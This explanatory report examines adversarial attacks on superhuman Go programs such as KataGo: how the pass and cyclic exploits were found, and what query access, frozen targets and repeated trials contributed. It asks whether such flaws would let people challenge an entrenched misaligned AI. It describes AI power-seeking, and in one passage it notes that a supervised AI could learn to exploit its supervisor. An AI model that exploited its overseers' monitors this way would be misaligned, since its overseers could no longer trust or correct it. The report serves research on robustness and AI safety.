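# Frozen Targets, Query Access and Repeated Trials: What Exploits of Game AIs Depended On, and Whether a Challenger to an Entrenched AI Would Have It

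## What do exploits of game AIs have to do with challenging an entrenched AI?

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, each trying to surround territory and capture the other's stones. In March 2016, sooner than many people had expected, a program named AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one, and Go programs have grown stronger since. One of the strongest is KataGo, an open-source program by the computer scientist David Wu that anyone can download and run. In 2022 researchers trained programs that beat KataGo almost every time but lose to amateurs. These programs won by using exploits, which are strategies that beat one particular opponent through a flaw in it without being strong play in general.

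Some AI safety researchers fear that a misaligned AI (one with goals its makers did not intend) could become entrenched by gaining power and working to keep it. If people later built another AI to dislodge it, this challenger would probably be the weaker of the two. The Go results look like evidence that the challenger could still win, but the strength of that evidence depends on whether it would have the same advantages the researchers had when they attacked KataGo.

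### How a Go program becomes superhuman

KataGo chooses its moves with a neural network and a search. The network estimates the probability of each possible next move and the chance of winning from the current position. The search then plays out possible continuations, mostly along the moves the network rates highly, and uses the results to correct the network's estimates. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) compares the network to a human player's intuition and the search to playing out moves in one's head. The number of positions the program examines before a move is called its number of visits, and more visits make it stronger.

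The network learns by self-play, in which the program plays many games against itself. After each game, the network adjusts to bring its move probabilities closer to the search's choices and its predictions of the winner closer to the actual result. A better network improves the search, which gives the network better examples to learn from. The opponent is always as strong as the learner, so the difficulty rises as the learner improves, without a human teacher.

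Real self-play falls short of the idealised forms that provably converge on a strategy no opponent can exploit. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) argue in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that some weak spots must remain, because perfect play is out of reach in a game with about 10^172 possible states. They add that self-play will already have removed most of the exploits that are easy to discover. The remaining exploits should be mainly in positions that the program hardly ever reaches when it plays itself.

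"Superhuman" therefore needs some care, because whether it applies depends on the program's settings. Wang and colleagues estimate that the KataGo network they attacked plays like a top-100 European player without search, and much better than the best humans with 4,096 visits per move. The word also describes typical games. In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (July 2024), Adam Gleave, who heads the non-profit FAR AI and co-led the attack, said that the team now prefers "typically superhuman". Wu said that strong Go programs are superhuman on average but not in the worst cases.

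KataGo is still stronger than the best human on even terms. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player in the world, beat it by two games to one in July 2026, but he had a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points at the start. The result gives some indication of the size of the gap between them. Nate Morse, a Go teacher whom Lantz interviewed about the match in *go lives*, still calls KataGo "100% superhuman", and thinks it played less aggressively than it should have because some of its handicap features were turned down.

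### Victims, adversaries and access

The AI system under attack is the victim, or target. An adversary is a program trained to beat one victim, and its strategy is an adversarial policy. In the 2022 work, the victim was a copy of KataGo. The adversary learned by repeatedly playing that copy instead of itself, and each practice game was one trial. The copy was a frozen target, meaning its strategy stayed the same while the attackers studied and played it.

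Game theory has a measure for how open a strategy is to this kind of treatment. Write u(σ, π) for the attacker's average result when the attacker plays strategy σ against a target playing π, and v for what the attacker would get if both sides played perfectly. Then

exploitability(π) = max over σ of u(σ, π) − v

and the σ that reaches the maximum is the best response to π. Take rock-paper-scissors, counting a win as +1 and a loss as −1, so that v is 0. Suppose a player throws rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. Always answering with paper wins 0.4 of the rounds and loses 0.3, so the exploitability is 0.1 per round. Always playing paper is also a hopeless strategy against anyone who notices it, and this is the typical shape of an exploit. In Go nobody can compute the maximum. An adversary that somebody has actually trained gives a lower bound: the victim is at least that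 exploitable.

An attacker's access determines what it can learn about the victim. With white-box access, the attacker has the network's weights, the numbers that encode what the network has learned. With gray-box access, it can't see the weights but can run the network on any input and read the output. For example, it can set up a position that would never arise in a normal game and see which replies KataGo rates highly. With black-box access, it can observe only the victim's behaviour, like someone who plays a Go program on a public server and sees its moves. Query access covers any arrangement in which the attacker can choose inputs and see the results.

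Wang and colleagues used gray-box access, which is available to anyone who can run a copy of the victim. People use it too, though more slowly. According to Morse, Shin played a long and notoriously complicated corner sequence without error in the second game against KataGo, having memorised KataGo's answers beforehand. Shin is far too strong a player for this to count as an exploit in the sense used here, but the preparation relied on being able to query KataGo before the match.

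### The result and the inference

KataGo at its stronger settings beats the best professionals. The adversary that Tony Wang and colleagues trained beat KataGo at superhuman settings in more than 97% of games. Wang, a novice Go player, then beat the adversary convincingly in a game that the team put online under *Human games*. That game was a flawed test because the adversary planned its moves as if Wang would reply like KataGo, but Gleave told Scientific American that the researchers beat their later adversaries "fairly easily" as well. Kellin Pelrine, a stronger amateur on the team, studied the adversary's play and then beat superhuman versions of KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, without computer help during the games.

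From here to an entrenched AI is a long way. The inference, with its steps written out, goes like this:

1. An agent that is much worse than KataGo at Go in general beats KataGo reliably.
2. So an AI can be far better at a task than nearly all its opponents and still lose to a weak one that has found a flaw in it.
3. Flaws of this sort are common in AI systems that learn by training, very capable ones included.
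4. An entrenched misaligned AI would be such a system, so it would have flaws of this sort.
5. People could build a challenger that finds one of these flaws and uses it, even if the challenger is weaker overall.
6. Therefore a human-built AI could defeat an entrenched misaligned AI.

The first step is an experimental result, and the second follows from it but was not obvious. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that games like Go become more transitive as skill rises, so that among very strong players, if A beats B and B beats C, A should beat C. The loop in which amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs is a counterexample.

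There is decent evidence that such flaws are common within a narrow family of systems. Gleave and colleagues report that ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and Fine Art, all superhuman Go programs, share the blind spot they found in KataGo, and that a team at DeepMind independently found a way to beat a version of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor. They also point to image classifiers, which a little invisible static can fool. It seems reasonable to extrapolate that an AI capable of taking and holding power would have flaws too, since no trained system will act perfectly in a world more complicated than Go. How many flaws it would have, and how serious they would be, is much less clear. A participant in the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a forum post from February 2023, said that KataGo might have either one or two bugs that further training could fix, or so many errors that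 a new adversary would always find one. A challenger would have much better prospects if the entrenched AI were like the second case.

Gleave and colleagues took their result as a warning about relying on AI in critical settings, and about using one AI to supervise another, because the supervised system could learn to exploit its supervisor. Huan Zhang, a computer scientist, told Scientific American that the work might "superficially suggest" that humans will keep important cognitive advantages for some time, but he thought the more important lesson was how little anyone understands these systems. Neither drew the hopeful conclusion that people could use such flaws to challenge an entrenched AI. Their views don't refute it, though, because a flaw that puts a system's users at risk can also help someone who wants to bring the system down.

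The argument depends mostly on step 5. If "could" in the conclusion means only that a challenger's victory is possible, the existence of flaws is nearly enough to support it, but the conclusion is too weak to plan around. If it means that a challenger would have a fair chance, someone has to be able to find a flaw and use it under the conditions an entrenched AI would impose.

### The objection

The attackers of KataGo worked under very favourable conditions. Their target did not learn, so a trick that worked once kept working. They had query access and could play as many practice games as their computers could manage, losing only computing time when they lost a game. Each side could only place a stone or pass, so KataGo could not refuse the opponent or interfere with the machine that was learning to beat it. An AI that held real power and meant to keep it might deny a challenger all of these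 conditions. The objection is that the Go results show what a weak agent can do to a strong one under laboratory conditions, but are little evidence of what it could do to a strong one that actively resisted.

Parts of this objection appeared in online discussion as soon as Pelrine's wins became news in February 2023. People there were debating a different question: whether a human professional could lose to an equally bizarre strategy, and if not, whether that shows something missing in current AI. One commenter thought the comparison with humans unfair because nobody can train against a person the way the adversary trained against the engine. The commenter called it "heavily load bearing" that the adversary could train against a very faithful simulation of the engine, in effect reading its mind, and could do so against stronger and stronger versions for as long as it needed.

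The first commenter's remark about mind-reading was closer to the truth than another commenter's objection that the researchers had merely trained a program against a frozen opponent, though the first commenter half-withdrew the remark in response. The adversary had no access to KataGo's weights, but its search used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. The first commenter was also right about the stronger and stronger versions. KataGo's entire training history is public, and the adversary started against an early, weak version and moved up to a better one each time it was winning often enough. Starting with weak versions helped because a beginner that loses every game has little to learn from.

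Another comment was that human experts who lose to a strange strategy remember it, or hear about it from others, so it will not work the next time, whereas a strategy that beats a Go program keeps working until someone retrains the program. This is true of KataGo. Wu had to add positions from the attack to its training from December 2022 on, with partial success, according to the project's page *Adversarial policies in Go*. But the comment is too generous to humans, as other participants pointed out, since swindlers make a living from tricks that everyone has heard of, and some people return to the same abusive partner many times. One participant was not sure what a program would find if it could replay the same human champion millions of times.

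All of this was argued without experimental tests. If an exploit depended on a condition, it would have failed without that condition. The Go experiments of 2022 could not show this alone, because all the conditions were present together in the main attack. But one can test it by removing or weakening a condition and seeing whether the exploit still works.

### Finding an exploit and using one

Finding an exploit and using it have different requirements, and different parties often do the two at different times. We therefore have to ask separately whether a condition was needed to find an exploit and whether it was needed to use it.

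Pelrine's games show the difference between finding an exploit and using one. A program needed hundreds of millions of training steps against a copy of KataGo to find the strategy. Pelrine, a human, could then use it after some practice, without running KataGo's network during the game or playing it a million times first. The rock-paper-scissors player who favours rock is a smaller example. An opponent who sees only the throws needs about two hundred rounds before the excess of rock is two standard errors above chance, but once the bias is known, anyone can exploit it by playing paper.

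A target that doesn't learn makes a flaw easier both to find and to exploit. The attacker needs a target that stays the same long enough to search, and the flaw must still be there when the attack takes place. Training against a stored copy meets the first need, but if the original keeps learning, the exploit might fail against it. This risk is greatest for a fixed attack, one that nobody retrains after the target changes.

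Attackers need query access mostly to find an exploit rather than to use it. The adversary program kept querying KataGo's network during its matches, but Pelrine's wins show that the strategy works without this. The queries can even go to a different system if it is similar enough to the target, because an exploit found on one system sometimes works on another, which researchers call transfer.

Searching for an exploit and using it differ most in how many trials they need. The search may take millions, while a reliable exploit needs only one. If an exploit works one time in twenty, an attacker who can retry freely will succeed after twenty attempts on average, but an attacker whom the target destroys after the first failure has only a 5% chance. The narrow set of moves limits both how much the attacker has to search through and what the victim can do once the attack is under way.

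So the step about building a successful challenger requires both that the challenger, or the people behind it, can find a flaw in the entrenched AI and that they can use it before the flaw disappears or the AI stops them. The chance of success is the chance of finding a flaw multiplied by the chance that the attack then works, so if either is near zero, success is unlikely however high the other is. Even if finding the Go exploits took unlimited practice games, a challenger might still find a flaw by practising on a copy of the entrenched AI. But an exploit that works perfectly on the copy may fail against the original, which may no longer have the flaw or may refuse to engage with the challenger.

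## How were the exploits of KataGo found?

Wang and colleagues learned of KataGo's main blind spot only after they had trained a program that exploited it. As far as they know, nobody had exploited it before, although amateurs and professionals had practised with KataGo since 2019. Their training process favoured whatever beat KataGo. In the first run, the program learned to exploit a flaw that mattered only when KataGo played with little or no search. After the team closed that flaw, a second run produced a program that exploited the main blind spot, which Pelrine later used too.

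### The threat model

In the threat model, which sets out what an attacker can know and do, the attacker controls one of the two players and has to win by ordinary play. It has only gray-box access, so it cannot use KataGo's weights. The weights are public, so the team gave up an advantage. Without them, an attacker cannot directly calculate which small change to an input would alter the output most. That calculation is a common way to make the noise that fools image classifiers.

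The victim's weights are also frozen. Wang and colleagues had in mind the common case in which a developer trains a model once and then deploys it without further training.

A high win rate alone would not have shown that the adversary had found an exploit, because training KataGo for longer or letting it search deeper also produces a program that beats the original. The team therefore tracked how much computation the adversary used and checked that weak players could beat the adversary. The adversary's network was also small, and needed about 1/48 as much computation to evaluate a position as the strongest KataGo network of the time.

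### Practice games against a frozen copy

The training loop looks like KataGo's self-play, with one of the two players swapped out. Wang and colleagues call it victim-play:

1. The adversary plays a game against the frozen copy of KataGo, choosing each of its moves with a search of 600 visits.
2. The training program keeps the positions in which it was the adversary's turn and discards the others, because the adversary is supposed to learn how to beat KataGo, not how to imitate it.
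3. The adversary's network adjusts towards the moves that its search preferred and the results that followed.
4. The improved network plays the next games.

Nothing in this loop rewards good Go, so if a poor move leads KataGo into a blunder often enough, training makes that move more likely. In self-play, training would also change the side that blundered, but here the copy of KataGo keeps the same weights however many games it loses.

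The adversary's network began with random weights. Starting from KataGo's weights would have broken the gray-box restriction, and the team also thought a random start would encourage the adversary to explore odd strategies instead of becoming a slightly better Go player. But a random network loses almost every game at first. The adversary reused KataGo's training code, which helps the network learn more from these losses by training it to predict other things besides the winner, such as which player will own each point at the end.

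### A search that uses the victim's own network

On each visit, KataGo's ordinary search walks down a tree of possible continuations until it reaches a position it has not examined yet. Where the searching player is to move at position x, the walk goes to the next position c with the highest value of

V(c) + α · p(c) · √(S(x) − 1) / (1 + S(c))

Here V(c) is the average estimated result over the positions the search has examined from c onwards, p(c) is the probability the network gives the move leading to c, S counts the positions examined from a given point onwards, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far, and the second favours moves that the network rates highly but the search has hardly tried. When it is the opponent's turn, the search reverses the formula and picks the reply that looks worst for the searching player, still using the searching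 player's own network.

An ordinary search assumes that the opponent chooses moves the same way the searching program does. This is sensible in self-play, where both players are the same program, but against KataGo it would have hidden the flaws that the adversary was meant to find. Suppose that a trap wins unless KataGo makes one particular saving move, and that KataGo's network gives this move a probability of 2%. An ordinary search that looks far enough ahead will concentrate on the saving move and rate the trap as a loss. The team's modified search instead samples KataGo's reply from its network's probabilities. It will sample the saving move about once in fifty visits, and rate the trap as winning 98% of the time.

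This model of the victim is exact if KataGo plays directly from its network, without searching. If KataGo searches before moving, it will sometimes find a saving move that its network rates as unlikely, and the model will underestimate KataGo's strength. Another variant runs a complete KataGo search at each of KataGo's turns in the adversary's tree. This predicts a searching KataGo well, but it multiplies the adversary's computation by the number of visits KataGo uses.

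The better model, which took more compute, sometimes made a large difference. Against KataGo at 8 visits, the adversary from the first run won 15% of games with the simple model and 88% with the better one. The final adversary from the second run did so well with the simple model that the better one didn't improve its results in tests up to 128 visits. But some of its losses came from wrong predictions. It lost 9 of 50 games against KataGo at a million visits, and Pelrine found that in 5 of the 9 it had a winning position and lost it. With the better model, it found the right move in each of these positions, although in one case this required simulating KataGo at 100,000 visits.

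The team never trained an adversary without query access, so it is uncertain how much harder the attack would have been without it. A black-box attacker could instead train a second network to predict KataGo's moves from its games. Wang and colleagues note that other researchers used tens of millions of time steps to train this kind of imitator when attacking simulated robots. They expected Go to need more. If they were right, query access mainly saved the attackers a very large number of trials.

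A later experiment gives some idea of what the search contributes during a match. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained an adversary against a hardened version of KataGo. The adversary won 81% of games with the modified search and 13% when it played straight from its own network. Switching off the search removes both its queries and its ability to look ahead, so the drop can't be attributed to the queries alone. Because the adversary still won some games without the search, some of the exploit must already have been in its own network.

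### Old versions as sparring partners

The adversary practised against a series of increasingly strong KataGo versions, which Wang and colleagues call a curriculum. These came from the project's public checkpoints, copies of the network saved at different points in its training. The first run used six checkpoints, starting about a quarter of the way through KataGo's history and ending with the strongest network. The adversary moved to the next checkpoint once it was winning more than half its games.

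The second run had 28 stages. It began with a very early checkpoint whose network was no larger than the adversary's, and went through nine more before it reached the strongest network, still without search. The team then increased the amount of search, roughly doubling it each time, until KataGo was examining 131,072 positions per move. In nearly all of these later stages, the adversary had to win three games in four to move on.

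Using an old checkpoint or a smaller search budget makes the victim weaker. Anyone who runs a copy of a program can lower its search budget, but the old checkpoints were available only because KataGo's developers had kept and published them. The usual list of favourable conditions leaves out access to earlier versions, which someone who obtained a copy of an AI system would not necessarily have.

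The old versions shared no single flaw that the adversary could learn early and keep exploiting. In the second run, the strategy that first beat the earliest checkpoint did poorly against later ones, and the strategy that eventually beat the strongest network no longer worked well against the earliest. The first run's adversary finally won only about 22% of games against the checkpoint it had started on. The early opponents probably helped mainly by losing often enough for the adversary to learn basic play, such as capturing stones.

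The team never attacked the original KataGo without using its earlier versions, so again the best evidence comes from the hardened version, which Tseng and colleagues had produced through nine alternating rounds of attack and defence. They then trained a new adversary against only the final version. This adversary won 81% of games when the victim used 512 visits. At 4,096 visits it won 4%, and further training stopped helping. An adversary that had gone through all nine rounds still won 42% at 65,536 visits.

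The comparison suggests that a target's history matters most when the target searches deeply, but it has two flaws. The adversary that went through every round used more than five times as much computing as the fresh one. The fresh adversary also depended partly on old versions, because its starting network came from an early part of the run against the original KataGo, and that run had used the public checkpoints.

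### The pass exploit

A game of Go ends when both players pass in succession. Wang and colleagues used a variant of the standard computer rules, in which each player scores for their own stones and for the empty areas that border only their stones. An empty area that touches both colours counts for neither player.

The first adversary exploited this by securing one corner of the board, letting KataGo take the rest, and scattering a few weak stones through KataGo's area. KataGo could easily have captured most of them, but it passed as if the game were already decided. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game. The adversary scored its corner, while its scattered stones stopped KataGo from scoring most of the empty points in the rest of the board.

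In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247, and won the 3 in which it did not pass. After KataGo's last move, its network always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%, and on average predicted a win by about 135 points when it was one move away from losing by 86. Some Go players dispute whether a win that depends on computer scoring is real, but the team had set these rules for KataGo, and KataGo had often played under them in training.

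This adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games (99.9%) against the strongest KataGo network playing without search. Its training took 91,800 games and 20.4 GPU-days, where a GPU-day is one day of computing on a V100, a graphics processor that data centres use for AI. This computing was 0.13% of the amount that went into KataGo.

The first run took little compute partly because the flaw was easy to find. A simple program that Wang and colleagues wrote by hand, which played random moves as near the edge of the board as possible, won 45% of its games as White against the same network. The first run began against an older checkpoint, which lost every game to a program that played random moves anywhere on the board. A network with random weights could therefore have started winning almost immediately, avoiding the difficulty that the curriculum was meant to solve.

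Even a little search protected KataGo. The adversary's win rate fell to 8% when KataGo searched with 16 visits, even with the compute-intensive model of KataGo's replies, and from 32 visits on the adversary could not exploit KataGo. The pass exploit is therefore poor evidence that a weak program can beat a superhuman one, since KataGo is not superhuman without search.

### Closing the first flaw

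The team then patched KataGo so that it could not pass while it had a legal move outside territory that was already completely safe. The patched version was about as strong as the original, winning 456 of 1,000 games against it when neither used search. The first adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

The patch tested a defence, but it also helped the search for a better exploit. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the team made it so that later adversaries would not get stuck on the pass exploit. An adversary that already wins nearly every game gains little in training from trying another strategy. Because the researchers had blocked the pass exploit in their own copy of KataGo, the adversary had to find a different way to win. Someone who could only play against KataGo on a public server could not have done this, even with unlimited games.

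The patch also created a new flaw. Go has standoffs in which the player who moves first loses stones, so both players should leave them alone. A program that isn't allowed to pass may have to move there anyway. In a side experiment, the team started an adversary from an early KataGo checkpoint instead of random weights. This adversary learned to set up such standoffs and beat the patched KataGo with them, but it lost to the unpatched version. This was only one run, but it fits the team's guess that a random start is better for exploration. It also shows that an exploit learned against an altered copy may depend on the alteration.

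### The cyclic exploit

The second adversary started again from random weights and trained against the patched KataGo. Its exploit depends on capturing. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to them are its liberties. An opponent who fills the last liberty captures the whole group and removes it from the board.

The adversary first places a small group that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds it, as a good player would, with stones that join into a closed ring. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from the outside, so that it can run out of liberties. KataGo could usually save the ring by connecting it to other stones or capturing a few of the stones around it, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late and loses the whole ring.

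A strong Go player on the team analyzed one typical game. Before the tenth move, KataGo's network estimated KataGo's chance of winning at above 90%. The adversary started building its small inner group at move 20, began the encirclement at move 74, and closed the trap at move 189. Until then, KataGo could have saved its ring and won by a huge margin with moves that a player with a few months' experience might have found. In most games, KataGo's estimate stayed above 99% for a long time and collapsed only shortly before the capture, often one move before it.

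Wu attributes the error to the way information about liberties spreads from stone to stone through KataGo's network. In a closed ring, the information can travel all the way round, and the network doesn't detect that it has returned to its starting point, so it counts the same liberties several times and rates the group as very safe. To test whether the ring shape matters, Wang and colleagues changed one or two stones in a position to break the ring while keeping the score, the best moves and the safety of every group practically the same. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. This ties the error to the closed ring, but it doesn't prove Wu's explanation.

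The adversary gives up most of the board to set up the exploit, so it has no other way to win if the exploit fails. In the sample games against KataGo at 10 million visits in *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary won by 90 to 168 points and lost twice, by 128 and 283 points.

### How the adversary arrived at it

The cyclic strategy developed in stages. The same Go player examined games from different points in the adversary's 545 million steps of training. Early on, the adversary beat the weakest checkpoint without any strategy a human could recognize. By about 220 million steps, it had learned to give KataGo a very large group with few liberties, surround that group with stones KataGo could capture at any time, and take the whole group when KataGo overlooked the danger. Only some of these groups were rings. The adversary could now beat the strongest KataGo network when that network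 played without search, but it won almost no games against it at 4,096 visits.

Rings became the adversary's usual method at around 270 million training steps. For a long time they too failed against KataGo with search, because the decisive mistake came so close to the capture that even a modest search could detect it. Near the end of training, at nearly 500 million steps, the adversary began to set traps in which the decisive mistake came earlier, and its results against search improved quickly.

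Progress was uneven, and at one point after the patch the team doubted that the method would beat the stronger KataGo and considered cancelling the run. The team let it continue because some processors were idle, and a few days later the win rate jumped. If the number of practice games had been fixed in advance, the team might well have concluded that KataGo had no flaw they could find.

### The results and what they cost

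The final adversary, always using 600 visits, had the following results against the strongest KataGo network.

| KataGo's visits per move | Version | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Original | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Original | 50 | 72% |

The adversary does at least as well against the original KataGo as against the patched one, so the cyclic exploit can't be a side effect of the patch. The figures for a million visits and more are less exact. The adversary won 36 of 50 games at 10 million visits, so its true win rate there could be anywhere between about 58% and 84%. KataGo also ran many parts of its search in parallel in those games, which makes it somewhat weaker for a given number of visits. But 10 million visits take more than an hour per move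 on a good home computer, so few people would face a KataGo that searches this much.

More search helps KataGo. In ten positions where it had made the losing move at 1,600 visits, it found a winning move in eight when the team gave it 500,000. But the adversary had partly adapted to deeper search during its training. In games against KataGo at 1,600 visits, an older version of the adversary captured the ring about 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save it. In the games that the final adversary won at 10 million visits, the gap was about 8.4 moves, so KataGo had to see further ahead. The team also gave KataGo a billion visits for each of five positions from games it had lost at a million visits, and it chose a losing move in all five.

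Training the adversary took 1.01 million games and 2,223 V100 GPU-days. Wang and colleagues estimate that this is 14.0% of the computing used to train the KataGo network they attacked. Their estimate for KataGo is a lower bound, so the true share may be smaller. KataGo had learned from 56.6 million games, about 56 times as many as the adversary. The adversary's games took more computing on average because KataGo searched so deeply in the last stages of the curriculum.

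A less reliable exploit took less computing to find. After 750 GPU-days the adversary won 65% of its games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits, and after 1,206 it won 94%. The second half of the computing raised the win rate by less than two points, though it also included the training against deeper search. An attacker who needed only one win and could keep trying could have stopped much earlier.

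The table lists each step of the method with the condition that made it possible. Some of the consequences in the last column come from experiments. Others are inferences, because the team did not repeat the whole attack with each condition removed in turn.

| Step | Condition it used | What would have failed without it |
|---|---|---|
| Train only on games against KataGo | A target that does not learn | KataGo could have learned from its losses, and the adversary would have had to keep finding new traps. Nobody tested this in the original attack. |
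| Play 1.01 million practice games | Unlimited trials | The exploit would not have worked against search. At 220 million of 545 million training steps, the adversary won almost no games at 4,096 visits. |
| Predict KataGo's replies with its own network | Query access | The adversary would have had to learn KataGo's habits from games alone, probably at the cost of many more trials. With a poorer model of a KataGo at 8 visits, the first adversary won 15% of games instead of 88%. |
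| Start from random weights | None | Nothing. The one adversary that started from a KataGo checkpoint found only a flaw that the patch had created. |
| Begin against old checkpoints | A published training history | The second adversary would have lost nearly all its early games and learned slowly, if at all. Without intermediate versions of a hardened KataGo, the adversary that Tseng and colleagues trained won 4% of games at 4,096 visits. |
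| Raise KataGo's search budget in stages | Control over the settings of a copy | The adversary might have learned only traps that search can see. The first adversary trained only against KataGo without search, and could not exploit it at 32 visits. |
| Forbid KataGo to pass | The ability to alter a copy | Training would probably have stayed with the pass exploit, which a small amount of search defeats. |
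| Win the match | A target that still has the flaw, query access, and only legal Go moves | A retrained KataGo might have avoided the trap, and the adversary would have predicted its replies less well without queries. An opponent with more options than placing a stone or passing could have refused to play. |

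## Why is a target that does not learn easier to exploit?

KataGo never learned from a loss, so the adversary could treat it as part of its environment, the way a solitaire player treats the deck.

### From two players to one

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, set out this idea formally. They begin with a two-player Markov game, which has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, and a rule T(s′ | s, a, b). The rule gives the probability that the game moves to state s′ if the attacker takes action a and the victim takes action b in state s. In Go, a state is the board position together with any earlier moves that still matter. Let π(b | s) be the probability that the victim chooses b in state s. As long as π stays the same, the attacker can average over the victim's choices:

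T_π(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b)

The victim's action no longer appears on the left. The game has become a Markov decision process, a problem with one decision-maker in which the chances of what happens next depend only on the current state and the action taken. Write Q(s, a) for the result the attacker can expect after taking action a in state s and playing as well as possible from then on. In a game that must end,

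Q(s, a) = average over s′ of [ reward + max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

has exactly one solution, and choosing the action with the highest Q in every state is a best response to the victim. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, approaches this solution by correcting its estimates after each game. All the games come from the same T_π, so an early game is as informative about the victim as a late one.

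If the victim learns, π changes from game to game, partly because of what the attacker does. Old games then no longer show how the victim plays, and the best response to its current strategy may lose to a later one. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, a 2024 paper, finds that learning against an adapting opponent can require a prohibitive amount of experience. Its efficient algorithms work only under an extra assumption about how the opponent responds.

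Experiments by Gleave, Dennis and colleagues with simulated robots show how much a fixed victim helps. Their adversaries trained for 20 million time steps, while the victims had trained for between 680 million and 1,360 million. In one game, a humanoid runner has to get past a humanoid blocker. The adversary, playing the blocker, never stood up. It won 86% of the games by lying on the ground in contorted positions, while an ordinary blocker won 47%. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner beat the adversary 99% of the time. The adversary had learned how this particular runner reacted to strange sights, and the runner, which was no longer learning, kept reacting the same way.

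### How researchers measure exploitability

The definition of exploitability already assumes a frozen target. The attacker picks its best response σ after the target has settled on π, and the target gets no reply. The definition compares the attacker's average result u(σ, π) with its result under perfect play, which is

v = min over π of max over σ of u(σ, π)

This is the lowest the target can push the attacker's best result, so exploitability is never negative. It is zero when π is optimal, so even a frozen target may have nothing to exploit. For example, a player who always chooses rock, paper or scissors at random with equal probability breaks even on average against anyone.

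A small change to a frozen strategy can make it much easier to exploit. *PokaiTrainer* (2026) tests an agent for competitive Pokémon against an opponent that knows its strategy. The test covers the part of the game the agent solves before a decision. On a scale from −1 to 1, the opponent gains 0.0004 on average if the agent randomises in the proportions its solver recommends, and 0.117 if the agent always takes its most probable action.

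In large games, researchers build an attacker and measure how much it wins. For poker, Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced an attacker called local best response. It has full access to the target's strategy and plays as follows:

1. It starts by giving equal probability to every private hand the target could hold.
2. After each action by the target, it looks up how likely the target was to take that action with each hand, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule.
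3. For each of its own options, it works out how often the target would fold and how many chips it would win otherwise, assuming nobody bets again.
4. It takes the best option.

This attacker needs no practice games because it can query the target's strategy. Its winnings, like a trained adversary's, are a lower bound on the target's exploitability.

The bound was high even for leading programs. The top three at the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition finished within 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand of each other (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). Lisý and Bowling found that every competition program they tested was more exploitable than a program that folds every hand, which loses 750 thousandths per hand. Slumbot, the runner-up, lost to the winner by only about 12 thousandths per hand, but local best response won as much as 4,020 thousandths per hand from it.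 With other settings, local best response won only 522, so a low score from one such attacker is weak evidence that a program is safe.

In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022) replaced the poker-specific rules with search and a neural network trained against a fixed opponent. They tested the method against fairly good strategies in seven games small enough that exploitability could be calculated exactly, and it found between 94.9% and 99.9% of the true value. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can come close to a best response when the target does not learn.

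Timbers and colleagues then attacked two versions of AlphaZero at Go, each examining 800 continuations, or "visits", per move. The stronger version, which won about 77% of the games between the two, was more exploitable. The attacker beat it in roughly 40% of games and the weaker version in roughly 20%. Training the attacker against gradually deeper search raised its win rate a great deal. Timbers and colleagues put the new rate at "around 90%", while Wang and colleagues read the same graph as 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 visits. The 65% figure is more relevant here, because Wang and colleagues estimate that this AlphaZero plays at least like a top-200 professional at 800 visits, and may be superhuman.

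Exploitability is also a poor measure of how hard a flaw is to find. In a small poker game, Timbers and colleagues compared always folding with a much more sophisticated strategy. The two had almost equal exploitability, 1 and 1.01, but the attacker took longer to learn to beat the second. Timbers and colleagues also suggest that the worst case may matter less if limited access keeps adversaries from probing an agent.

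Researchers still measure exploitability this way. Savcı (2026), in *GARIP*, froze programs that had learned board games by self-play and trained a new opponent against each. In Othello, these opponents won 94% of games against a program trained by plain self-play and 55% against one trained by the most robust method.

Freezing a learner can make it look more exploitable than it was while it was still learning. In rock-paper-scissors, two players who keep adjusting to each other by simple gradient steps cycle through strategies, although their average strategies approach the optimum. After 5,000 steps in Savcı's experiment, their latest strategies had a combined exploitability of 1.999, out of a possible 2. An attacker facing either player frozen at that point would win almost every round. If the player were still learning, the attacker would also have to predict where it was in the cycle.

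### A frozen player and one that learns

Suppose a frozen rock-paper-scissors player throws rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The best response is paper, which earns an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 points per round if a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1. Because the player never changes how it plays, an opponent who keeps throwing paper gains an average of 250 points over 1,000 rounds and 25,000 over 100,000.

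Now suppose the player learns with a rule called Hedge. The player keeps a running total G_i of what each throw i would have earned against the attacker's past throws, and chooses throw i with probability proportional to exp(η·G_i), where the learning rate η sets how quickly past results shift the probabilities. Hedge limits how much any attacker can win. To prove this, let W be the sum of exp(η·G_i) over the three throws.

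1. At the start every total is 0, so W = 3.
2. Each round multiplies W by the average of exp(η·g_i), where g_i is what throw i earns in that round and the average uses the player's current probabilities. Since g_i lies between −1 and 1, a standard inequality called Hoeffding's lemma makes this factor at most exp(η·ĝ + η²/2), where ĝ is the player's expected result in the round.
3. After T rounds, W is at most 3·exp(η·Ĝ + η²T/2), where Ĝ is the sum of those expected results.
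4. W is also at least exp(η·G_best), because it includes the term for the best single throw.
5. Combining the two and taking logarithms gives G_best − Ĝ ≤ (ln 3)/η + ηT/2.

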